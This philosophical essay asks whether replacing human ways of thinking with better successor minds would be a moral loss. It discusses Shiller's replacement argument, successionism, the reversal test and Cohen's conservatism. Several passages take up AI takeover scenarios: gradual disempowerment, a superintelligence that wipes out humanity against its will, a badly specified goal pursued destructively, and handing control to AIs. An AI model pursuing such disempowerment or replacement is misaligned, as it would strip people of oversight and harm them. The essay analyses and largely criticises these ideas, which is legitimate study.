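# The moral significance of losing human ways of thinking to posthuman minds

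## What a human way of thinking is and how it could end

The human way of thinking includes sorting the world into kinds, arguing in sentences, experiencing things from inside one body, and teaching others to do the same. Some philosophers now ask what would be lost if this way of thinking ended, and whether anything would be lost if minds that did better by every available measure replaced it. Those minds might be artificial, heavily modified humans, or a species that evolves from ours. Whichever of them takes over humanity's leading place can be called "successor minds".

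The question belongs to a field that Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls existential ethics, the study of what human extinction would mean morally. Torres dates systematic work on the full range of views to about 2015. The field started late partly because hardly anyone in the West believed before the nineteenth century that humanity could die out. Most of the literature is still about the death of the species, which overlaps with the end of a way of thinking but is a different event. Artificial intelligence has made the end of a human way of thinking seem less remote. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that most participants think computers with subjective experience are possible in principle.

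### Four things the phrase can mean

A way of thinking is a pattern of concepts, reasoning, feeling and attention, together with the practices that keep it going. These parts can exist separately, and some are much more likely than others to be unique to humans.

Concepts are the easiest part of a human way of thinking to test. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others; an orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took human judgments of this kind from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. Every model grouped the items into something like the human categories, well above chance, but most models' typicality rankings correlated with the human ones at less than 0.2,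 where 1 would be a perfect match. The team needed access to the models' internals, so it had to leave out closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude, and today's strongest models may do better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a more positive result. It used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model has to supply the word that fits a description, and found that human-like conceptual structure emerged from predicting text. However, all these models learned from human writing, so considerable overlap is to be expected, and a mind that developed differently might use different categories.

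Reasoning is less obviously unique to humans, since any mind that does arithmetic correctly has to respect the same truths, and a successor that knows more than we do must somehow infer well from evidence. But the format of human thought may be peculiar to us. People think largely in beliefs and desires that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that only language users can have beliefs, because believing something requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and that understanding comes from comparing one's views with other people's in a common language. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, imagines descendants who share a rich non-linguistic workspace and no longer need words to exchange thoughts. Natural language would fall out of use, and sentence-shaped belief might disappear with it, though these descendants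 could still be formidable thinkers.

Of the parts of a human way of thinking, felt experience most plausibly depends on a particular kind of body. Roden draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who traces the ordinary human sense of self to our senses and muscles belonging to a single organism. A swarm intelligence made of many mobile units might have experiences that belong to no particular subject. A review of Roden's later book, *Posthuman Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the difficulty of understanding posthuman experience to Thomas Nagel's point that there is something it is like to be a bat, but we cannot grasp it from our own perspective. Humans presumably share some experiences, such as pain, with other animals. Whether they could share any with machines depends on whether the right functional organisation is enough to produce experience, which the sceptics in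 *Futures with Digital Minds* doubt.

Thinking depends on practices outside the head that are easy to overlook. Roden points out that the ability to multiply large numbers depends on inherited numerals and learned routines such as long division. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that anyone came before it. These people's brains would be as good as ours, yet Frick thinks a lot of what we mean by humanity would be gone. Other minds could take up some human practices, for example by extending a proof or joining a legal system. It is harder to say whether a funeral or a joke would remain the same practice if no humans took part.

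Frick also lists what he thinks is special about humanity, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. No other known species has all of these. But the list does not include a human body, and Finneron-Burns observes that uploaded minds or advanced AI might have every capacity on it. If human thinking has a value that successors could not supply, we probably won't find it by listing impressive capacities.

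### How it could end

The most direct way for human thinking to end is for humanity to die out and leave no successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, calls this final extinction, and uses terminal extinction for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, with or without successors. Others use the terms differently. In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, "terminal" covers only the case with no successors. Final extinction would end human thinking in every sense, but it would also end all the other sophisticated thinking we know of, so it is a poor guide to what was valuable about human thinking in particular.

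In replacement, intelligent machines or engineered descendants already exist when the last humans die. Torres has a further category, normative extinction, for cases where the successors lack something they ought to have. The usual example is a population of intelligent machines with no consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so in his sense humanity survives even if such successors completely replace humans. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them is content for human thinking to stop.

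*Homo sapiens* could also disappear gradually, without there ever being a last human, if each generation edited its genes or wired its brain to machines a little more than its parents did until the species had turned into something else. Torres calls this phyletic extinction. Human thinking has changed a great deal before without anyone calling it an ending, so we need a criterion for what counts as one. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes two. People who want to conserve existing things of value will ask how closely our descendants resemble us in mind and body. Those who care mainly about the quality of the values that govern the future can accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for the right reasons.

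Finally, humans might survive but stop thinking for themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe incentives that could lead to this. Once a task looks likely to be automated, people and firms have less reason to develop the skill, and neglecting the skill makes automation more attractive. Competition favors automation in the economy, culture and government alike, so the institutions people would usually use to resist are under the same pressure. Material prosperity might hide the process. Finneron-Burns considers the extreme case, in which dependence on technology makes people lose their intelligence, and judges that humanity would have ended even though humans lived on.

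*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and notes that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans decline. Kulveit and colleagues are also writing about the loss of human influence, which doesn't establish that human thinking would be lost. People often keep up a skill after it is no longer useful, and they still play chess even though computers play it better. Disuse could severely reduce human thinking without ending it.

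### Posthumans without a human essence

Modifying or replacing humans raises the question of when a descendant stops being human. Loosely, a posthuman is a being whose capacities or form of life lie well outside the present human range. Roden thinks we should not sharpen this definition in the obvious way, by naming the essential features of humans and calling any descendant that lacks one posthuman. He argues in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is.

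Roden defines the posthuman by its separation from the human, modelling the definition on the way biologists can treat a new species as a population that has split off from an old one. Members of *Homo sapiens* are human in a narrow sense. The "Wide Human" is the entire network of people and their creations, including languages, cities and legal codes. A thing belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to how the network operates, so toothbrushes and pet pigs both belong. A "wide human descendant" is anything produced by a technically mediated process from part of the Wide Human or from an earlier wide human descendant. Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of a being that has. The 2018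 paper restricts this to agents, because otherwise every discarded mobile phone would count as posthuman.

An AI system that people have to build, power and maintain is not posthuman by this standard, however clever it is. The definition also doesn't imply that posthumans would be better or worse than us, or even hard to understand. Disconnection and the end of human thinking could therefore happen separately. An uploaded mind that broke free of human institutions could be posthuman and still think exactly as its original did. If humanity let its skills lapse, it would lose much of its way of thinking even if no posthumans existed. Roden also concedes that the thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, which limits its use for identifying posthumans.

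### Loss, worse outcomes and wrongs

Whether any of these endings matters depends on what kind of value the way of thinking had. Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. A language can have both. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo writes that several philosophers have recently appealed to humanity's final value as a reason to prevent extinction, in addition to the welfare of future people, and argues against this view.

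Even if they are right, the reason they have found may be only pro tanto, meaning that it counts for something but stronger reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend gives you a reason of this kind. If you break the promise to take a child to hospital, the reason still counts, which is why you apologise afterwards.

A moral loss here is the ending of something valuable that gives reason for regret, even if the exchange was a good one. A family may move to a house that is better for everyone in it and still be right to feel sad about the old one. Such a loss need not make things worse overall, because reasons can be outweighed without vanishing. Calling an outcome worse means comparing whole histories of the world from no particular person's point of view. Mogensen adds that such a ranking has some bearing on what we ought to do, though it may not be the only thing that does.

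Saying that a loss wrongs someone is a further claim, because it requires a person with a complaint. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four possible complaints against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and they would undergo psychological trauma. On a contractualist view, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only the last two complaints are admissible. This doesn't make the loss of civilisation good or neutral, but a contractualist who regrets it has to do so on grounds other than that it wrongs someone.

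Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, maps the debate using a similar distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Almost everybody agrees that the process would be bad if it brought suffering or early death. Equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct can also be bad because of what it prevents. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than our continued existence, although most of their defenders condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

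Torres graphs how bad a catastrophe is as a line that rises with the number of dead. When the last person dies, the line goes flat for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist, and turns down for the pro-extinctionist. The disagreement is clearest when nobody dies early, as when humanity ends because everyone freely decides not to have children. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in that outcome, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications.

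### The test case

In the childless world, no one is harmed along the way, so only the result is left to judge. The same kind of thought experiment works for ways of thinking, with successor minds added. Suppose we could choose between two futures. In future A, human thought continues. In future B, no one thinks in a human way any more, but the successor minds have higher welfare, know more and are more morally consistent than the people of A, and nobody killed or coerced anyone to bring B about.

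B's minds may agree with us about arithmetic, and may even sort fruit from furniture as we do, but none of them thinks in the characteristic human pattern, though records of it may survive. Since B scores well on welfare, its inhabitants must have lives that can go well or badly for them, which rules out machines with nothing at stake. B might have come about through voluntary replacement, gradual modification or disuse. Roden would object that we cannot evaluate posthuman lives before there are any, and as a point about prediction this seems right to me. I assume B's scores anyway, because the issue is whether anything would be missing even if they were correct.

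Torres's map narrows the dispute to people who believe in further losses, but does not fully settle it. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in the passage to B, since the process harmed no one. A pro-extinctionist who objects to conscious life as such, as the philosopher David Benatar does, has little reason to welcome B, which is full of conscious life. If extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives or the completion of science, B's minds can provide these, and more of them. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, points to singing, friendships, family celebrations and jokes, which consist in human activity or depend on it, and on a strict reading B has none of these.

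Finneron-Burns goes further, concluding that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. *‘Humanity’* defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends once machines replace us, even if they can do everything we did. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a change of species need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Finneron-Burns's conclusion is much stronger than the claim that B involves a moral loss. Someone could prefer B to an empty planet, or even to A, and still think that something worth regretting had been lost.

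## The argument that better minds should replace us

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further than Bostrom in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once we can make artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should create them, let humanity die out, and leave them the planet's resources. On this view, we should choose future B over future A, and our reluctance to do so probably comes from a bias towards our own kind.

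### Shiller's premises

Shiller starts from two assumptions about future engineering. The first is that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever kind of free will we have. Shiller only sketches a defence of this assumption. Neurons control our behaviour, and artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do, so the right arrangement of such parts should behave as we do. If a being behaves like us because similar processes go on inside it, we have much the same grounds for thinking it has experiences as we do for thinking other animals have them.

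The second assumption is that human vices would be comparatively easy to leave out. Evolution favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we age, want things we cannot have, and treat outsiders cruelly. Shiller sees no need to pass any of this on. The assumption looks weaker now than in 2017, because Shiller pictures designers choosing a mind's traits. Today's leading AI systems pick up much of their character from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty and bias, and their developers only partly control what they learn.

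The moral part of the argument starts from the widely accepted view that we should not enrich ourselves a little by leaving future generations a ruined climate. This view is surprisingly hard to justify. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so the people who suffer from the warming would never have existed under that policy. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that we made them worse off. Most of us still think ruining the climate is wrong. Shiller turns that judgment into the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist.

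Replacement is a matter of conferring benefits, so the argument for it needs a second principle, Future Beneficence, which is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. Like the first principle, it applies whoever ends up existing. Shiller argues that it is hard to hold the first principle and reject this one. We can't separate them by holding that making people worse off is more serious than failing to make them better off, because when our choice determines who exists, nobody in particular ends up worse off than they would have been. A rule against harming future people can then only mean that we must not choose a future with less well-being over one with more, and anyone who accepts that has already accepted a reason to choose the better future.

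A critic might answer that ruining the climate pushes history off its course, while declining to build a utopia leaves it where it was. Shiller doubts that history has such a course when so much depends on what we decide. Shiller also argues that nearly every large policy does both good and harm to the distant future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This isn't enough to establish Shiller's conclusion, because someone could let a dam's benefits make up for its damage and still deny that we must provide benefits where there is no damage to make up for. The climate argument is harder to resist, because a critic has to explain why ruining the climate is wrong without appealing to the fact that a worse-off population replaces a better-off one.

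Shiller's use of the principle resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in human reproduction, but Shiller thinks it should make no difference if the child with the best prospects is artificial. Shiller adds that the case for replacement is even stronger than the case for selecting one child, because every later generation would also have the advantages.

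Replacing humanity with artificial minds is a much larger change than selecting an embryo. A couple who select an embryo add one person to a world that remains human. If every couple chose an artificial child, the last people who think in a human way would be dead within a lifetime or so, although no couple had chosen that result. Procreative beneficence gives parents no guidance about that result, because it compares one possible child with another and assumes that the surrounding world stays the same.

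Even if artificial lives would be better, humans and artificial beings could both exist. Shiller argues for choosing between them because resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive could support artificial beings more efficiently. The argument for extinction therefore depends on scarcity and would be much weaker if there were enough for both. In reply to an objection about diversity, Shiller allows that small human communities could remain.

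The proposal is also gentler than the phrase "engineer our extinction" suggests. Shiller does not defend forcing the change on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. People who want biological children may well have a right to them. Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but not that it is a duty. With these limits the proposal comes very close to the passage from A to B, so critics need an objection other than violence.

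### Flaws, repairs and a possible reductio

Some people think we are better off with our imperfections. An achievement may matter partly because we could have failed, and a life in which everything went right might be happy but pointless. Shiller largely agrees, but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had exactly the right set of obstacles. We don't act as if we did. Nobody teaches a child to mismanage money so that being solvent will mean more later. And if certain flaws do make a life better, designers can include them, by making beings that die, have gambling problems, or keep failing at love because they are neurotic.

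This argument works against anyone who thinks human flaws are the best flaws to have, but not against someone who values a particular way of living with limits and has no view about whether it is the best. The first assumption doesn't require artificial minds to be alien, and Shiller imagines them falling in love and writing novels full of self-doubt. But the argument also shows that if designers choose traits for the sake of well-being, as Shiller proposes, they will keep a human pattern of thought only where it is the best one for that purpose. Shiller thinks our present mixture of limits is unlikely to be the best.

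Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that evolution did not produce bodies that are easy to repair, that our traits come from complex interactions between genes and environment, and that AI is advancing much faster than our ability to cure emotional problems. Even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space. The claim that humans will be hard to improve is a forecast, and advances in medicine might prove it wrong. But the objection might not save human ways of thinking even if it succeeded. People who no longer feared death or envied their neighbours might think very differently from us, so perfecting humanity could also lead to B, only more slowly.

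At the end of the paper, Shiller notes that the argument could be read as a reductio, meaning that one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. A sceptic could hold that we will never be able to make artificial minds, or to know that we have made them. Shiller calls this very reasonable, but anyone whom better science later persuades would still face the moral question. A sceptic could also hold that we owe future generations very little, though few people believe this. Or there may be something of value in us that successors could not replace. The only candidate Shiller can see is that nature produced us without a designer, and Shiller thinks it arbitrary to treat that as a great virtue, but concedes that the paper might have overlooked something.

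In the test case, B's inhabitants have real welfare, so doubting that they have minds is not an available objection. Defenders of human thinking who also care about future generations must therefore argue that something in us is irreplaceable. One may suspect, as Shiller does, that we believe this only because we are the ones who would disappear.

### Testing for status quo bias

Psychologists have good evidence that people favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The survey offered everyone six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per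 cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias in ethics. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, we should ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people would say no, which commits them to thinking that our present intelligence is a local optimum, a level from which a small change either way makes things worse. Very few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be surprising if ours happened to be one. The objector then has to explain why it is, and if they don't, we have reason to suspect this bias.

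A second version, the double reversal test, starts with a poison that gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A new gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by enough to cancel the effect, so surely we should use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to see why it would have been bad to use the therapy had there never been any poison.

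The case for preserving particular features of human thinking does badly on these tests. People who are uneasy about descendants with twice our memory rarely wish that we had half of it. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selected for reproduction, not happiness, in an environment without books or abstract mathematics, so we can't assume it has already found the best level. Anyone who wants to keep every human capacity at its current level needs to explain why that level is best.

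How to apply the test to a whole way of thinking is less clear, because a way of thinking is not a quantity that goes up or down. The closest reverse of replacing us with better minds is replacing us with worse ones. Most people would refuse both, but they might do so because they object to replacement itself, even if they don't think human minds are the best possible. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The change from A to B is about as large as a change can be. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

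Even where the test applies, there are legitimate ways to pass it. One is to show that the burdens of making a change would outweigh its benefits. Making everybody four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so Bostrom and Ord accept leaving height as it is. Ending human thought would presumably involve much heavier burdens, including the grief of people who watched it disappear. These are a reason for caution about any real replacement, but they cannot count against B, which came about without harming anyone. Bostrom and Ord also think people tend to exaggerate such burdens, since we bear them once and the benefits are permanent.

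Pointing to the risks of replacement is another way to pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. They reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected gains, and imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no idea that poetry or science would follow. The example is a good one, but replacement is probably irreversible, while a society that postpones it can still go ahead later. That favours waiting while we are unsure what the posthuman society would be like, though it gives no reason to refuse replacement for ever.

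The most important way to pass the reversal test is to have a reason for keeping what already exists. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, begins with New Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it did much better than the old formula in blind taste tests. Customers rebelled because they did not want the company to withdraw the old drink, though they had no complaint about the new taste. Nebel argues that a bias toward the status quo can be fully rational when the existing thing is valuable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen develops this idea in his conservatism.

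Nebel's reason for preferring the status quo is deeper than the mere fact that it is the status quo, but it applies only while the thing being preserved exists. Suppose, in the test case, that B's minds were already here and we were the proposed replacements, perhaps because humans scored higher. By the same reasoning, B's minds would have a reason to keep their own way of thinking. Bostrom and Ord might take that as a sign of bias, since the preference flips depending on which minds came first. A conservative can accept it calmly, much as people accept that they would have loved a different child if they had had one.

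The reversal test therefore challenges someone who thinks B is worse than A. It has little force against someone who agrees that B is better but regrets what would be lost, because that person never claimed that human thinking was optimal.

### Who wants a successor now

When Shiller defended this idea in 2017, it had few open supporters. It is now called successionism and has a social scene. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool for human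 flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

Faggella's case rests on consciousness, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it for now, but if AI could carry it much further and have experiences we cannot imagine, Faggella thinks we should let it. This is close to Shiller's argument. Effective accelerationism, a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, has a different basis. According to Vox, Verdon believes the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that we should speed this up, even at humanity's expense. A universe could become more intelligent without anyone in it being happy, so someone who accepts Shiller's argument has no particular reason to accept Verdon's.

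Others at the symposium wanted to change humanity but keep some version of it going. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has expressed similar hopes. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* pairs Altman's recent statement that OpenAI wants tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them", with a 2017 blog post in which he hoped for a successful merger with machines. If merging means uploading our minds, human thinking might not survive it, so a person can sincerely reject replacement and still be working towards something like B.

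Nobody seems to have counted the successionists. Vox says the view is not fringe. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people hold it but that they are in very influential positions. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may be one of them. He reportedly said at a party in 2015 that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Panickssery, in *why i am not a successionist*, has the impression that many people in AI safety would also accept replacement if the AI were sufficiently aligned, meaning that it had good goals. These are all impressions from people close to the field, who may be describing different groups.

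More people may expect human control to end without wanting it to. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, thinks many in the industry tacitly assume this will happen, because firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't. *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) discusses the plan to let AIs take charge and reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject it. It also expresses dislike of the plan, but identifies no better one except not building superintelligent AI. As with gradual disempowerment, the loss of control need not end human thinking.

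The Vox reporter argues against the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. If so, there is no cosmic vantage point from which Faggella can compare humans and machines. But B's minds would presumably be valuable to themselves too. The objection gives humans a reason of loyalty to favour humans, but it does not by itself show that anything would be missing from B.

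### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, attributes successionism's appeal to the relief it offers from uncomfortable, conflicting thoughts. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to imagine machines outdoing us at everything we are proud of, yet people have learned from the last few centuries to associate technology with progress. Successionism removes the discomfort because, if our replacement would be a triumph, the people building it are heroes and the future will be good.

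Kulveit thinks the doctrine could have arisen without anybody designing it for this purpose. People recombine existing ideas, and the combinations that relieve the most tension tend to spread. These ideas include disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, faith in inevitable progress, and the thought that AIs are our children. The economist Robin Hanson takes the last idea further and counts AIs literally as our descendants. Chatbots may add to the effect, because those that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and attention.

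Even if all of this is correct, it does not show that successionism is false. A belief can be both comforting and true, and an engineer's wish to be a hero has no bearing on whether artificial minds could live better lives than ours, or on whether Shiller's premises are right. Kulveit, who considers successionism false and dangerous, explicitly leaves the question of its truth to an appendix. But if people adopt the view because it relieves distress, its popularity among AI researchers is weak evidence for it, however well they understand the technology.

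Either side can use psychological explanations like these against the other. A comment under Kulveit's post complains that it analyses opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same thing about the AI safety movement. Successionists can attribute our attachment to human thinking to status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord handle this better than most, because they use the psychological explanation to shift the burden of proof and then discuss how someone might meet it.

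In an appendix, Kulveit objects more directly that humans are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until humanity is wiser. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery. Finally, Kulveit accuses successionists of sliding between the claim that some form of succession would be desirable one day and the claim that the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes would be good. The first claim may well be true, but it does not imply the second.

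### Whether a likely successor would qualify

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend artificial successors only as a last resort. They think human extinction would be a great loss and want successors ready in case something like climate change or an incurable virus makes it unavoidable. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her sick daughter. Real robots might similarly copy the memories, tastes and affections of particular people. Since voters would struggle to agree on which people and traits to copy, Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm choose.

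Lavazza and Vilaça say that our heirs should be conscious, or at least rational. They think robot heirs probably would not be conscious but would still save part of what was valuable in the human world. The robots could treat one another well and add to knowledge, and might even restart life from its chemical ingredients and guide its evolution towards beings like us. Lavazza and Vilaça also consider a superintelligent AI that wiped us out against our will. They suggest that even this AI could be a "super-successor", because humans made and educated it, and it would contain much of what we had been and done.

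Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, thinks that last suggestion unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the AI that destroys us is not conscious and relentlessly pursues a goal we specified badly. Told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, it might give everyone cancer to get more experimental subjects. Its makers built it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir.

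Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much even if they behaved well. Few people would accept many extra years of life if they had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or became superb pianists in that time. Similarly, a planet of machines like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could take science and art further than we have with nobody there to notice, and Erler questions whether that would have much value. The sleepwalker example is persuasive about what we want for ourselves, but a little less so about what is good for the world, since someone might think it good that a proof exists even if nobody ever enjoys it. Still, that seems very little to leave in place of humanity.

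Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that the heirs are still worth creating, though not to hasten our end, and that we can prepare them while doing everything possible to survive. They object to the word "rogue" because it makes a disobedient AI sound like a conscious agent with bad intentions. They concede much on the main point, now locating the robots' value in preserving the human heritage and in creating new life that could become conscious "and thus value in the full sense". They also suggest hybrid successors that combine electronics with lab-grown human brain tissue, which might have a better chance of consciousness.

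That is a reasonable defence of carefully designed successors. It does not justify the "super-successor", because choosing a kinder word for a disobedient AI gives us no reason to think that it has experiences or cares about anything we would recognise. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI successors would be more acceptable if, besides being conscious, they were clearly distinct individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, would give an AI a reason to study physics, but few would give it a reason to write music. Future B's inhabitants are conscious by assumption, so if Erler is right about the successors we are likely to get, an argument for choosing B gives us no reason to let those successors replace us.

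## Valuable things that a better replacement does not make up for

Shiller's only candidate for something irreplaceable in us was our undesigned origin, but G. A. Cohen's conservatism offers another. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If Cohen is right, we have a reason to keep human thinking even if it isn't the best kind available.

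### Cohen's bias towards what exists

Cohen opposed the British Conservative Party all his life. His conservatism is about valuable things, and people of any politics can share it. The essay grew out of an argument at All Souls, the Oxford college where he held a chair. Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death, explains in an *Editor's Preface* that Cohen was responding to a proposal that the college accept outside funding. Cohen later replaced All Souls with a fictional college because he feared critics would mock the argument as the parochial concern of an elite institution.

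Cohen thought All Souls College should not change in ways that destroyed its identity, even if the college that replaced it would promote research better. His view still allows a good deal of change. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without becoming a different institution.

The general argument depends on the difference between a valuable thing and the value it carries. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better statue, but only by destroying a fine one. Cohen thinks a curator who happily agrees has the wrong attitude to the old statue, treating it as a container for beauty that is worth keeping only until a fuller one turns up. It makes sense to say we will value a painting until something better comes along, but it would be odd to say we will cherish it until then. Cohen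 holds that anything valuable for its own sake is worth cherishing, and if we think a thing is worth cherishing, we have a reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaces it. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value can regret that nobody replaced a lost statue, but has no reason to regret the destruction itself.

A utilitarian can deny that all valuable things are worth cherishing. Perhaps growing attached to particular people and paintings is a good habit because it makes life go better, although no painting strictly merits attachment. That would explain why we won't swap a painting we love for a better one. But Cohen's claim also covers valuable things that nobody is attached to, and the intuition against replacing those seems much weaker.

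Cohen applied the idea to human nature. He wondered whether wanting humans to continue as they are meant wanting them to keep their bad features too, and gave the example of a genetic change that would eliminate envy. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he says he would not want to remove all our faults, partly because they are "part of the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. He adds that these creatures are also us, which is a separate reason, based on loyalty.

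This is more radical than saying that envy has hidden benefits. On Cohen's view, even if envy were entirely bad and the world better without it, we might still have something to regret when the last envious creatures disappeared. The argument also does not require human nature to be special, since it would justify protecting whatever nature we happened to have. Pugh and colleagues count this as an advantage over older objections to human enhancement, whose proponents had to explain why traits produced by blind evolution deserve protection.

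The bias has limits, and it can even favour enhancement. Pugh and colleagues imagine Charles, who takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage. He gives up one existing part of himself to save something he values far more. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that enhancement may be essential to maintaining our present values. So a conservative can welcome many improvements to the people of future A, but in future B everything the bias would protect is gone.

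### Frick on the final value of humanity

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) makes a related argument about humanity as a whole. Frick wants to explain why our survival matters without relying on the idea that we should bring as many happy people as possible into existence.

Frick's argument starts from the claim that not only individuals but also species, languages and cultures seem to have final value. When the last speaker of a language dies, many of us think that something valuable has been lost besides the speaker's life. Frick claims that humanity is valuable in the same way because of its special capacities, such as complex language and a sense of history. The argument then holds that responding properly to such value involves seeing a reason to sustain what has it. If someone claimed to value a language for its own sake but saw no reason to keep it going, we would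 doubt that they valued it. So if humanity has final value, we have a reason to sustain it.

Valuing humanity's survival need not give us a reason to have more and more people. Similarly, anyone who cares about tigers has a reason to ensure that tigers survive, but no obvious reason to fill the world with them. Frick's argument also fits ways of thinking better than an argument about statues does, because a species or a language outlives its individual members or speakers.

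Frick's main concern is whether to let humanity die out, but in future B humanity has a successor. Finneron-Burns observed that successors might have every capacity on Frick's list. If those capacities are what make humanity valuable, Frick's argument seems to support B at least as strongly as A. To favour A, we have to add something like Cohen's claim that we should cherish the valuable thing we have, as well as the qualities that make it valuable. In 1979, the philosopher Robert Adams similarly held that we could legitimately prefer the continuation of humanity to its replacement by a more excellent species.

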